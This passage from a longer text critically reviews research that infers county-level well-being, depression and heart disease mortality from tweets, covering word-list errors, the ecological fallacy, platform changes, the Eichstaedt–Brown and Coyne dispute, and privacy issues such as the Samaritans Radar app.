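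Giorgi and colleagues repaired this by stretching the estimated ages and incomes to match national surveys of Twitter users, merging any group with too few people into its neighbour, and adding to each county's sample a few imaginary users who match the census. In the example above, ten imaginary users would cut the weight of the two older people from 10 to 5.5. With these repairs and weights for income, tweets explained about 50% more of the variation in life satisfaction, roughly 30% instead of 20%. The average gain over the four outcomes was 18%. The researchers chose the settings that worked best on these same outcomes, so the gain on a new outcome would probably be smaller.

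Weighting changes how much each Twitter user counts, on the assumption that a 70-year-old who tweets resembles one who doesn't. Better statistics can't remove the need for this assumption, because a county's lonely pensioners with no internet connection are missing from the data whatever weight their tweeting neighbours get.

### Counties with more positive words and lower well-being

The method researchers use to score words can affect their estimates more than how they weight people. Jaidka and colleagues compared several scoring methods on the same tweets and checked each against Gallup's survey. They kept the 1,208 counties with enough tweets and at least 300 people who answered Gallup's questions about life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness.

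Counties whose users wrote more of LIWC's positive words had less satisfied residents, with a correlation of −0.21. LabMT's happiness ratings also correlated negatively with satisfaction, at −0.27. LIWC's negative words went with lower well-being, as expected, and models trained on labelled sentences or on people's survey answers also gave results in the expected direction. The best method learned which topics go with high Gallup scores in other counties. Its estimates correlated with the survey at 0.51 to 0.64, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it was tested on.

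The reversal came largely from "lol", "love" and "good". On social media "lol" can signal amusement, flirting, irony or sympathy, so it is a poor sign of mood. Misleading words like these were most frequent in the South and Southeast. Some words classed as negative, such as "dangerous", "frustrating" and "embarrassing", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better educated people use them more.

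Removing the three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from labMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Both changes correct the direction, but a correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2% of the variation in happiness between counties. Jaidka and colleagues also needed the survey to identify which words to remove, so a researcher with tweets from a country without such a survey could not tell that "love" was a problem.

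Income and education explain most of the rest. An index of the two correlated at 0.59 with life satisfaction and at −0.40 with LIWC's positive words, so poorer counties used more of these words and were less satisfied. If income and education alone linked positive words to life satisfaction, the two would correlate at −0.40 × 0.59, or −0.24, slightly stronger than the −0.21 in the data. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, the link between LIWC's positive words and well-being was no longer significant.

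Controlling for income and education also shrank most of the other correlations, including those of the better methods. The trained models had learned to associate "mortgages" and "taxes" with high well-being, which works for counties because home owners and high earners write about them. But the census already publishes every county's income and education, and an index of the two predicted life satisfaction about as well as the best language model. Tweets therefore add only what income and education don't predict. Some of the trained models did explain differences in happiness beyond these two, but much less than a correlation of 0.64 suggests.

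A later study got the opposite result for positive words. Mayor and Bietti (2023), in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, scored 30 million tweets from October and November 2018 in 1,069 counties. As expected, counties with fewer positive words had more days of poor mental or physical health. The studies used different years and health measures, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The direction of such a score can't be trusted in a new dataset without a survey to check it.

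Mayor and Bietti's other signs of depression include the use of "I" and similar words, and swearing. Both were more frequent in counties with a larger share of Black residents (standardised coefficients of 0.33 and 0.60). The researchers expected this, since deprivation and discrimination harm mental health. But Rai and colleagues found no link between "I" and depression among Black participants. A county with many Black residents could therefore look more depressed on this measure even if its residents' mental health were no worse than elsewhere.

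### What a county's score implies about its residents

Psychologists had good reason to expect positive words to indicate well-being, since happier people do use slightly more of them. Among 2,321 Facebook users who had answered Gallup's questions, Jaidka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 between LIWC's positive words and well-being. That correlation is tiny but positive, while the county-level one was negative.

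An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that people rate their lives from 0 to 10:

| | Poorer county | Richer county |
|---|---|---|
| Share who often write "lol" | 80% | 30% |
| Average rating of those who do | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Average rating of those who don't | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Average rating of the county | 6.16 | 7.06 |

In both counties, people who write "lol" are a little happier than their neighbours, but the county with more of them is less happy. Concluding from the last row that "lol" is a sign of an unhappy person would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from a relation between groups. Researchers made the reverse mistake when they took a word list that suits individuals and applied it to counties, wrongly assuming that the relation would hold there too.

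A model that correlates strongly with well-being across counties may correlate only weakly across individuals. The trained models that did well on counties also had correlations in the right direction for the Facebook users, but all were below 0.25, so none explained more than about 6% of the differences between people. Averaging over thousands of residents cancels out most individual differences and leaves broad ones such as wealth. A health department might reasonably use such a model to compare counties, but an insurer would learn almost nothing about an applicant by running it on her posts.

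Giorgi, Yaden and colleagues (2023) give the same warning about their own results in *Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media*. Predictions from Twitter language correlated with counties' opioid deaths at 0.65, compared with 0.52 for predictions from surveys, demographics and access to healthcare combined. The most useful words were about sadness, boredom and dreading long shifts, not drugs. This doesn't mean that someone who complains about their shifts is at risk of an overdose, and quite possibly the people who died weren't on Twitter at all.

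### Why a reliable score can still be wrong

Mangalik and colleagues report that their weekly county scores are more reliable than Gallup's. To measure reliability, they randomly split a county's users for one week into two halves and subtracted the difference between the halves' average scores, in standard deviations, from 1. Reliability exceeded 0.8 in counties with at least 50 users and reached 0.9 in those with at least 200, so they chose 50 and 200 as their two thresholds.

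Those figures follow almost entirely from the number of users. If each user's score were the last digit of their phone number, the averages of two random halves of 200 users would typically differ by about 0.11 standard deviations, for a reliability of 0.89. With 50 users, the reliability would be 0.77. Most counties had more than the minimum number of users, so phone digits would be about as reliable as the published scores. The thresholds keep a few people from dominating a score, but they don't show that the score measures depression.

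A stricter figure in the same paper compares the differences between counties with the noise within them. With at least 50 people per county and year, it was 0.97 for the depression scores and 0.33 for Gallup's question about sadness. Phone digits would score about zero, so counties do differ consistently in how depressed their wording seems. But they also differ consistently in how often people write "lol", so consistency alone doesn't show that the scores measure depression. Jaidka and colleagues repeated their comparison with tweets from 2012–2013 and from 2015–2016 and found much the same pattern both times, including the misleading results for positive words.

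Checking whether the scores are valid requires evidence from outside the tweets. Mangalik and colleagues compared their scores with a Gallup panel that asked Americans about sadness and worry during the pandemic. Across the panel's 22 weeks, the national depression score correlated with sadness at 0.34 and the national anxiety score with worry at 0.67. With so few weeks, the plausible range is about −0.10 to 0.67 for depression and 0.35 to 0.85 for anxiety, and probably wider, since neighbouring weeks resemble each other. The anxiety score therefore very likely follows national worry, but the national figures alone are inconclusive for depression. The paper also gives the same two correlations for a different comparison, across 262 counties, which may be a copying error.

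The scores matched Gallup's survey less closely for smaller areas, though the match was still statistically significant for single counties in single weeks. The scores are meant to be useful at that level, but Gallup has too few respondents there to check them well. Mangalik and colleagues don't treat the survey as a gold standard, partly because sadness is not the same as depression. They also say they can't tell whether more depressive language in a county means more diagnoses.

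Their scores also correlated more strongly than the survey did with county figures such as income, unemployment and health. Given the comparison of word lists above, this is limited reassurance, because a score that mostly detected poverty could easily do the same. Scores also tended to rise in weeks with major events. For example, depression scores rose after the murder of George Floyd, as did Gallup's sadness figures.

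*Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety* (2025) uses the same weekly scores to estimate how much a county's anxiety changed after its first COVID-19 case or death. Surveys were too sparse for this, and the available one had no data from before March 2020. But a first death changes what people write about as well as how they feel. If words about illness raise the anxiety score, calm discussion of the news will raise it too.

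### City and country

Estimates from tweets and from surveys differ on where in the United States people are most distressed. Iacus, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*, used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to score 2.6 billion tweets from 2013 to 2023 on 46 aspects of well-being, from happiness to loneliness. They trained it on tweets that other models had labelled, after 12 people corrected the labels. For depression, they compared the results with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates of how many adults in each county have at least 14 bad mental health days a month.

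In the CDC's data, distress rises by roughly three percentage points from the most urban counties to the most rural, while depression in tweets falls slightly. Iacus and colleagues attribute this difference to stigma and poorer internet access, which would make rural people less likely to write about distress. After adjusting for the year and how rural each county was, they found that counties with more distress in the CDC data had slightly more of it in their tweets.

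Stigma is a plausible explanation, but the study inferred it from how rural a county is instead of measuring it. Almost no result could have counted against this explanation, since more depressed rural tweets would have been taken as agreement with the CDC. Iacus and colleagues describe their index as a measure of what people express and advise against reading it as the prevalence of an illness. They had no reliable ages or sexes, so they did not reweight their sample to the census, and the 1–2% of tweets with a location come from people who chose to share it. A state that used the tweets to decide where to open clinics would send money to the wrong places.

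Which counties seem better off also depends on what is measured. With the same tweets, Iacus and Porro (2025), in *Two Americas of Well-Being*, found that rural counties expressed more satisfaction with life and urban counties more happiness. The difference may be real, since life satisfaction is a judgment about one's life as a whole and happiness is a passing feeling, but it may also reflect what people in each place tend to tweet about. Even two methods of scoring the same feeling can differ considerably. The index's happiness score correlated at only 0.62 with a separate sentiment score computed from the same tweets. A later paper, *Religious expression and well-being across countries and regions* (2026), treats such indicators as measures of what people who post express, and says that comparisons between places and periods still need validation.

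### When the platform changes

Google Flu Trends is a well-known warning about tracking health through what people type. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu rates from searches, faster than the CDC could count visits to doctors. Its engineers had tested about 50 million search terms against 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence or because they are popular every winter. David Lazer and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2014 that the system had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point giving about double the CDC's figure. They partly blamed changes Google had made to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, which altered what people typed. Projecting forward the CDC's figures from a few weeks earlier gave better estimates. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

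County scores can also become less accurate when the platform changes. Testing a model on counties it has not seen guards against coincidental matches, but not against later changes to the platform. Gradual change seems to do little harm. When Jaidka and colleagues used a model trained on tweets from 2012–2013 to predict well-being in 2015–2016, its performance fell only a little. But over a longer period, the correlation between a county's life satisfaction and its happiness in Iacus and Porro's data fell from 0.81 in 2014 to 0.50 in 2016 and 0.44 in 2022. This may reflect a real change in Americans' lives, but Twitter also changed how it recorded locations around 2019, and its users changed throughout. Iacus and colleagues argue that a language model can handle new slang without retraining. They may be right, but that doesn't correct for a change in who is posting.

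Twitter changed more abruptly when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In *X-pressing Intimacy*, Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared tweets from before and after the sale, using 824,000 in which people seemed to disclose a mental health condition or suicidal thoughts and 266,000 ordinary tweets. In the disclosures, LIWC's anxiety words fell by 24% and its sadness words by 18%, with no significant change in the ordinary tweets. Words like "I" rose by 11% in the disclosures and fell by 7% in the ordinary tweets.

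Researchers have used all three kinds of words as signs of depression or anxiety. An index built on emotion words would have shown these users getting better after the sale, and one built on "I" would have shown them getting worse. Neither conclusion would be safe, because Pal and colleagues did not follow individual users and can't tell whether the same people changed how they wrote or the mix of users changed. They also compared nearly five years before the sale with about three months after it, from late October to the start of February, so the season could explain some of the change.

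Tracking what happened next became much harder after Twitter ended free access to its data in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The archive that Iacus and colleagues used stops on 12 July of that year, when academic access closed. According to Nieman Lab, researchers could previously get a 10% sample, roughly a billion tweets a month, at low cost. The new basic plan allowed 10,000 tweets a month for $100, and plans for large customers cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. At the basic rate, collecting the billion posts that Mangalik and colleagues scored would take more than 8,000 years.

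Access may improve somewhat in Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, now called X, €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access to data (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these failures and gave it six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, 2026, *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*). The law is meant for research on the risks that platforms pose in the European Union, so a study of well-being in Ohio probably wouldn't qualify.

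Recent work on other platforms doesn't yet replace the county scores. *Mental Health Self-Disclosure on Social Media throughout the Pandemic Period* (2025) analysed comments on Reddit's forum for the United Kingdom. The daily proportion of comments expressing each mental health condition hardly changed over the whole period, though anxiety rose faster than usual in the week the government announced the lockdown. The study covers one forum for a whole country, and Reddit accounts don't list where their owners live. Assigning them to counties would require guessing from what they write, which Mangalik and colleagues rightly avoided.

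*CognitiveSky* (2025) monitors Bluesky, a smaller network that attracted many former Twitter users. It collects public posts containing words such as "depression", "therapy" and "burnout" as they appear, and labels each with an emotion. Such a system can show how the mood of conversations about mental health changes from day to day, but not how many people are struggling, because it misses posts that describe distress without these words, such as one from someone who says she hasn't got out of bed since Tuesday.

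## The dispute over Twitter language and heart disease

The best-known health claim based on tweets grouped by county comes from Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues (2015). *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* reported that tweets predicted a county's heart disease death rate slightly better than ten standard risk factors combined, including smoking, diabetes and income. Brown and Coyne (2018) reanalysed the data in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?* and concluded there was no good evidence that such tweets add anything useful.

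The two sides often argued about different claims because the 2015 result can be interpreted in three ways. There is fairly good evidence that tweets can predict death rates in counties the model has not seen, little evidence that they add to what ordinary statistics already show, and almost none that they reveal a psychological cause of heart disease.

### The 2015 study

Johannes Eichstaedt, who later led the Facebook study of emergency patients, and his team began with 826 million tweets from June 2009 to March 2010. They could place 148 million of these in 1,347 counties, where more than 88% of Americans live. For each county they took the death rate in 2009 and 2010 from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. They used age-adjusted rates so that counties with many retired people would not look unhealthy for that reason alone.

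The researchers counted how often each county's users wrote words from eight dictionaries, including ones for anger, anxiety and positive emotions. Counties with more anger words had more heart disease deaths (a correlation of 0.17), and counties with more positive-emotion words had fewer (−0.11). These links are weak, with anger words accounting for about 3% of the differences between counties in heart disease deaths. Among 2,000 automatically generated topics, those full of swearing and insults had the strongest correlations, up to 0.27. After adjustment for income and education, seven of the nine harmful-looking topics that the researchers highlight still passed a strict correction for the number of tests, but the favourable ones did not.

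They then combined all the words, phrases, dictionaries and topics in one model, trained it on nine tenths of the counties, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The comparison model used the percentages of Black, Hispanic, married and female residents, income, education, and the rates of smoking, diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure. The last column converts each correlation r into the chance that the model's predictions would correctly pick the county with the higher death rate from a random pair. If the predictions and the rates follow bell curves, that chance is 0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π.

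| Predictors | Correlation with actual death rates | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter language | 0.42 | 64% |
| Ten standard factors | 0.36 | 62% |
| Both together | 0.42 | 64% |

The advantage of tweets over the ten factors had a p-value of 0.049, and the gain from adding tweets to those factors had a p-value of 0.026. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Twitter users are much younger than most people who die of heart disease, and Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge that "the people tweeting are not the people dying". They suggest that young adults' tweets reflect the economic, physical and psychological environment they share with their older neighbours.

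### The suicide test

Heart disease develops over decades, whereas suicide depends much more on a person's recent state of mind. Brown and Coyne reasoned that if tweets measured the psychology of a community, they should track suicide at least as well as heart disease. They repeated the dictionary analysis with suicide rates, which were available for 741 of the counties:

| Dictionary | Correlation with heart disease deaths | Correlation with suicide |
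|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Negative relationships | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Disengagement | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Negative emotions | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Anxiety | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Positive relationships | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Positive emotions | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Engagement | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Counties with angrier tweets had fewer suicides. Even more surprisingly, counties that tweeted more about hiking, romance, and family and friends had more suicides, while those that tweeted more about binge drinking and reality television had fewer. The significant correlations remained significant after adjustment for income and education, the two controls used in the 2015 study.

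Eichstaedt's team replied within weeks in a preprint, *More Evidence that Twitter Language Predicts Heart Disease*. Eichstaedt also described its results in a signed review of the critique, which PeerJ published in its *Review History*. Suicide is more common at high altitude, with a correlation of about 0.5 across counties, and in rural areas, where people are more isolated and own more guns. When the team controlled for altitude and rural population, the links between tweets and suicide were no longer significant, but all the significant links with heart disease remained significant. The team also tested the number of mentally unhealthy days that people report in a CDC survey, which it considers a more directly psychological measure. This number correlated with the dictionaries in the same directions as heart disease, and about as strongly.

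Brown and Coyne did not accept this, and doubted that many counties are high enough for thin air to affect anyone's mood. They said they had wanted to show that the same method could produce an equally convincing story about another cause of death, not to predict suicide. Eichstaedt, in *Response to Rebuttal Letter*, answered that the comparison was unfair, because his team had chosen its controls from the research on heart disease while Brown and Coyne had ignored the research on suicide. The editor largely agreed with Eichstaedt and required Brown and Coyne to change their conclusions and their title, which had begun "No Evidence That Twitter Language Reliably Predicts Heart Disease" in the submitted version.

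Eichstaedt's team makes the stronger argument about suicide. The exchange still weakens the 2015 dictionary results, because it shows that a correlation of this size can survive adjustment for income and education and then vanish after adjustment for another variable. The heart disease correlations have also survived adjustment for altitude and rural population, but another variable might still remove them. The survey of unhealthy days doesn't settle what the tweets measure either. Eichstaedt told Brock (2018), in *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?*, that "the jury is still out on this" when asked whether tweets detect heart disease in particular or something that underlies most diseases.

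### North and south

Brown and Coyne also split the counties into a northern and a southern half, along a line through the middle of Missouri and Kansas. These are the correlations with heart disease deaths after adjustment for income and education:

| Dictionary | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Disengagement | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Positive emotions | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | −0.19 | 0.04 |

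With about 670 counties in each half, chance can shift a correlation by roughly 0.08, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. In the South, anger words had no link with heart disease, and counties that used more positive words had slightly more deaths from it.

Eichstaedt's review called this an open research question that affects most studies of an area as large and varied as the United States. That is fair, but it doesn't explain the result. Anger presumably affects arteries the same way in Georgia as in Michigan. The words may be used differently, as "lol" and "love" were in the county well-being scores, or the northern correlations may come from something else that varies between northern counties. In either case, the dictionaries don't work as a nationwide measure of community anger. The critics did not run the full prediction model separately on each half, so the result is stronger evidence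 against the psychological interpretation than against the prediction.

### Dropping "love" and keeping "hate"

The dictionary of positive relationships at first gave the wrong result, because counties that used its words more had more heart disease deaths (a correlation of 0.08). The word "love" accounted for over a third of the uses of the dictionary's words. The researchers read a random sample of tweets containing "love", found that most were about loving things rather than people, and removed the word from the dictionary. The correlation fell to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

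Brown and Coyne also removed "hate" from the negative-relationships dictionary. It made up 41.6% of the words the dictionary counted, and people use it about things as well as other people. Without "hate", the dictionary's correlation with heart disease, adjusted for income and education, fell from 0.107 to −0.005.

The 2015 researchers did have some independent reason to treat the dictionaries differently. Before the main analysis, human raters read 200 tweets for each dictionary and judged whether the word expressed the intended idea. It did in 75.5% of tweets for negative relationships and 55.5% for positive relationships. But the researchers looked closely at "love" because its result was surprising, and words that give the expected result tend to get less scrutiny. It is safer to fix the word lists before seeing any death rates.

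Their own supplementary tables also show how much the results depend on individual words. In the anger dictionary, "hate" correlated with heart disease deaths at 0.23, but "damn" at 0.03 and "hell" at 0.01. In the positive-emotion dictionary, "great" correlated at −0.15 and "happy" at 0.06. If each dictionary measured a single emotion, its most common words should at least correlate with heart disease deaths in the same direction.

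### Loud users and missing words

The analysis gives each county equal weight, however few people tweeted there. Brown and Coyne found nine uses of one swear word and its variants in Jefferson County, Washington, and 9,271 in Montgomery County, New York, which has less than twice as many people. They suspect that a few angry people in Montgomery County wrote most of the 9,271. But they compared the counts with population, while the 2015 study measured swear words as a share of all words, so part of the difference may come from Montgomery County having more tweets in the sample.

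It is still reasonable to worry that one person's tweets could skew a county's results. Someone who posted twenty ten-word tweets a day would write about 54,000 words in nine months. Twitter's 10% sample would include about 5,400 of those words, more than a tenth of the 50,000 a county needed to enter the study. Such users could help explain why anger scored over 12 times higher in Jackson County, in rural Indiana, than in Clay, a similar county less than 100 miles away. Brown and Coyne add that Jackson had the lower heart disease death rate. That proves little, because with a correlation of 0.17 the angrier of two counties has the lower death rate about 45% of the time.

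Later work has partly fixed the problem. In their reweighting study, Giorgi and colleagues kept only accounts with at least 30 posts and counties with at least 100 such accounts, and averaged over people instead of tweets.

Another flaw was that several common ethnic slurs, and the words "Jew" and "Muslim", did not appear once in the 148 million tweets, presumably because Twitter had filtered its sample before releasing it. A dataset without such words is an odd basis for measuring hostility. Eichstaedt's team acknowledged that it had not known about the missing words, which were also news to the other side.

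### What death certificates record

The recorded death rates also have problems. According to Brown and Coyne, the rate for atherosclerotic heart disease ranged from 13.4 per 100,000 people in East Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to 185.0 in Richmond County, New York. Each place recorded about 7,000 deaths in the two years, so small numbers don't explain the gap. The rate varied nearly fourteenfold across the counties, compared with about threefold for cancer. Doctors often disagree about which heart condition killed someone, and autopsies are rare, so some of the difference probably comes from how doctors fill in death certificates.

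Eichstaedt replied that hundreds of health studies rely on these CDC figures, and that errors in them would make prediction harder. He argued that if a model can still predict the recorded rates in counties left out of its training data, it reflects a real pattern despite the errors.

This is the strongest part of his defence, and it works for random errors but not for errors that follow geography. Suppose doctors around New York write "atherosclerotic heart disease" more often than doctors elsewhere. People there also tweet more about the Yankees. A model could learn that baseball talk goes with high recorded rates, then correctly predict the rate of a New York county it had not seen, without having learned anything about health. In the suicide analysis, the strongest topic correlation that Brown and Coyne list (−0.32) was with a baseball topic that included "Yankees", which looks much more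 like a sign of region than a protection against suicide.

The random split into ten groups can't rule this out, because most counties in the test group have neighbours in the training group. Holding out whole states at a time would be a better test. Counting all deaths from heart conditions together would also remove the effect of a doctor's choice between similar labels. An anonymous reviewer raised that possibility in PeerJ, but neither side seems to have reported either test.

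### Predicting counties the model has not seen

Brown and Coyne ran the original software and reproduced its results, though they don't think this makes the study valid. The 2018 preprint added a larger and more recent sample of tweets, and Brock reports that on this sample the Twitter model again made better predictions than standard demographic measures.

An independent team, Schneuwly, Grubenmann and colleagues (2019), also repeated the analysis in *Correlating Twitter Language with Community-Level Health Outcomes*. They used 147 million tweets with exact coordinates from June 2014 to June 2015, and heart disease death rates for 803 counties. The topic method from 2015 gave a correlation of 0.31, lower than the original 0.42. A newer method, which represents the meaning of each tweet as a list of numbers and averages these over the county, gave 0.46.

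A correlation of this size is not much use for estimating a county's actual rate. The newer method's predictions were off by 13.4 deaths per 100,000 on average. If the rates follow a bell curve with the spread that Schneuwly and colleagues report, guessing the average rate for every county would have given an average error of about 12.8. The method could rank the counties to some extent but did not estimate their rates any more accurately than guessing the average. Brown and Coyne similarly found that the 2015 paper's maps of actual and predicted death rates in the Northeast differed by three or more of their 14 shades in 53% of the coloured counties, although Eichstaedt and colleagues describe the maps as showing "a high degree of agreement".

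Eichstaedt told *The Pennsylvania Gazette*, in "A Twitter Eclipse of the Heart", that the model could estimate heart disease from tweets in parts of the country not used to train it. In the tests, those parts were counties picked at random from the 1,347 that had plenty of tweets and enough deaths for a published rate. The 1,796 counties left out had a median population of about 13,000, compared with 78,000 for those included. They were also poorer and had higher death rates, where rates were available. The places that most need an estimate are therefore unlike those used in the tests, and many probably have too few tweets to produce one.

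### Adding to ordinary statistics

The evidence that tweets improve on ordinary statistics is a correlation of 0.42 against 0.36, which means ranking two more pairs of counties in every hundred correctly. Brown and Coyne argue that with 1,347 counties a real improvement should have produced much smaller p-values than 0.049 and 0.026, and they call these evidence of no effect. That is too strong, because a small difference can be hard to confirm even with a large sample. But the p-values are probably too low, since the test treats every county as independent and neighbouring counties resemble each other. Brown and Coyne also point out that the CDC publishes a rate only for counties with at least ten deaths a year, which left out 131 counties more populous than the smallest example they give. A slightly different selection could have raised the p-value of 0.049 above the 0.05 threshold.

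Adding the ten factors to the tweets did not significantly improve the prediction, so the tweets seem to contain most of the factors' predictive information. Eichstaedt and colleagues draw the same conclusion and describe Twitter language as a possible marker for them. But the ten factors were a weak basis for comparison. The county figures for smoking, obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure were statistical estimates derived largely from state-level surveys, and access to good healthcare was not included. Tweets may have predicted better partly because they show how poor or unhealthy a county is more accurately than these rough estimates do, and better local statistics could close the gap.

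Brown told Brock that the comparison is in some ways irrelevant, because the best predictor of a county's future heart disease rate is its current one. Eichstaedt called this "trivially true" and said his team wanted insight into the disease more than forecasts. This aim is reasonable, but it gives up the most practical argument for the model. A health department can look up death rates to see where heart disease is common.

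The evidence that tweets help predict death rates is stronger for opioids than for heart disease. In the 2023 study by Giorgi and colleagues, a model with tweets, demographics and socio-economic figures clearly outperformed a model that had every measure except tweets and also covered access to healthcare (p below 0.001). Adding those other measures to the tweets raised the correlation with actual death rates only from 0.65 to 0.68. Schneuwly and colleagues provide no such evidence for heart disease, because their published results compare ways of analysing tweets with each other, not with income or smoking.

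### Looking for a cause

Eichstaedt and colleagues write that their correlations do not show causation, but they end by suggesting that community-level psychological factors "should become the focus of intervention". Brown and Coyne objected that nobody would intervene on something that was not a cause. Eichstaedt replied that they had overstated the paper's claims. The results section supports his reply, although the closing suggestion supports their objection. Newspapers went further. According to Brock, the *Telegraph* reported that angry tweeting could increase your risk of heart disease. That claim commits the ecological fallacy, because the study did not follow individual tweeters.

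A psychological explanation would require anger or stress to cause heart disease in individuals, which is itself disputed. Both sides cite a 2009 meta-analysis that found an overall association between heart disease and anger and hostility. The critics point out that it found no significant link in the studies that fully controlled for people's behaviour. They also cite a study of over 150,000 Australians in which the link between distress and heart disease shrank with each adjustment, until measurement error could explain what remained.

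The tweets also cover only nine months, while arteries narrow over decades. About 3.5% of Americans moved to another county in 2010. If moves were independent, about half of residents would change county at least once in 20 years, though the true share is lower because the same people tend to move repeatedly. Eichstaedt's co-author Lyle Ungar told Medical Xpress (2015) that the tweets probably reflect long-term traits of a place, which he compared to the "drying out of the wood" rather than the spark. That fits the slow course of the disease, but the 2015 study has no earlier tweets to show that these traits lasted.

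The study by Schneuwly and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that a model can predict many diseases by learning who lives in a county and how they spend their time, without detecting anybody's emotional state. In their data, tweets predicted diabetes (0.73), skin cancer deaths (0.72) and lung cancer deaths (0.68) much better than heart disease. The model relied on features of African American English to predict diabetes, which is most common in south-eastern states where that dialect is common, and on talk of outdoor activities to predict skin cancer. The researchers left out emotion dictionaries because these made no difference to the predictions.

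To test for a cause, researchers would need to show that a county's language changes before its death rate does, and that the change isn't a result of rising poverty or people moving in and out. No one appears to have tried this, and heart disease is a poor choice for such a test because it takes so long to develop.

Researchers have since used heart disease deaths mainly to test new methods. For example, *Residualized Factor Adaptation for Community Social Media Prediction Tasks (2018)* tests a method that combines tweets with county income, education and age. *Linguistic Methodologies to Surveil the Leading Causes of Mortality*, a review of 38 Twitter studies, cites the 2015 finding to support using tweets to monitor death rates. No health agency appears to have used the heart disease model to make a decision. Schneuwly and colleagues, one of whom worked for the insurer Swiss Re, raise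 the possibility of applying a county model to one person's posts, but none of these studies justifies doing so.

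## Privacy, consent and law when emotion is inferred from writing

Unlike a county's score, a depression score attached to one account is a record about a particular person, the account's owner, even if she doesn't know about it or it is wrong.

### A health fact the writer never stated

Suppose a woman tweets for a year about night shifts, her cat and being awake at four in the morning. She chose to make each tweet public, but she has never said she is depressed and may not think she is. If a program scores the tweets and stores "probably depressed" beside her name, it creates health information that none of them contained. She can't prevent this by being careful about what she discloses, because she doesn't know which words affect the score. *Emotion Recognition under Consideration of the Emotion Component Process Model* (2021), a study of emotions that people express indirectly, notes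 that writers may not be fully aware of the state that software infers.

If a score wrongly marks a writer as unwell, an employer who sees it might treat her as if it were true. She is also unlikely to correct a score she has never seen.

Engineers have mostly tried to protect the input text. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025), in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, reviewed 62 papers that propose technical privacy protections for software that infers emotions from faces, voices, writing or body signals. Thirty-nine described the input data as sensitive, and far fewer described the inferred emotion that way. Encrypting public tweets would protect text the writer has already published, while whoever ran the program could still read the inferred emotion score.

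### Who knows, who can refuse and who sees the result

People's control over such scores varies with the setting:

| Setting | Who knows about it | Who can refuse | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with consent | Everyone who takes part | Anyone the researchers ask | The researchers |
| Research on public posts | Usually none of the writers | Only people who had already deleted or locked their posts | The researchers, and readers of any post they quote |
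| Platform monitoring | Users who have read the terms or the news | Mostly only people willing to leave the platform | Company staff, sometimes parents or emergency services |
| School monitoring | Families, if the school tells them clearly | Few pupils, since they need the account for schoolwork | Company reviewers, school staff, sometimes parents or police |

Much of the research falls in the second row. Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 47 predicted the state of individual users, but only 14 had given questionnaires to consenting participants. Many of the people scored probably never found out. A researcher's prediction seldom changes anything for the person it concerns, but when a school flags a pupil's writing, a police officer can end up in the classroom. Pupils are also the least able to refuse, and a mistake could harm them most.

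### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched a free Twitter app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases that people in distress tend to use. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* gives "I hate myself" as an example. When the app found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. In its launch statement, Samaritans (2014) described the app as a safety net for calls for help that friends might otherwise miss.

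Subscribers had agreed to this, but the people they followed had not, and the app did not notify them. According to *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), a petition against the app, it was monitoring over 900,000 accounts by the day after its launch. Critics pointed out that a follower might be a stalker or a bully, who would get an email whenever the person was most vulnerable. People with mental health problems said they would have to censor themselves on a site where they found support. At first only organisations could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets. The charity later let individuals ask too, but they had to know about the app to do so. Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, apologised a week later, closed it for good on 10 March 2015 and deleted its data.

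The charity mainly argued that the tweets were public and subscribers could see them anyway. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, rejected this argument in a letter of 19 December 2014, which a blogger obtained under freedom of information law and published in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). The app had stored users' identifiers, the tweets it had tagged and a count of flags against each person. The ICO considered these personal data, and said that some were very likely sensitive data about mental health because the app's stated aim was to find suicidal people. It also held that an alert from a respected charity carries more weight than the original tweet, and that people would not expect their tweets to trigger one.

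The ICO also cited media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, and asked whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair. The basis of that figure is unclear. According to the blog's headline, the charity had failed to comply with the law, but the ICO concluded that the app was "unlikely to be compliant". The ICO had received no complaints showing that anyone suffered damage during the nine days.

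### Crisis Text Line and Loris

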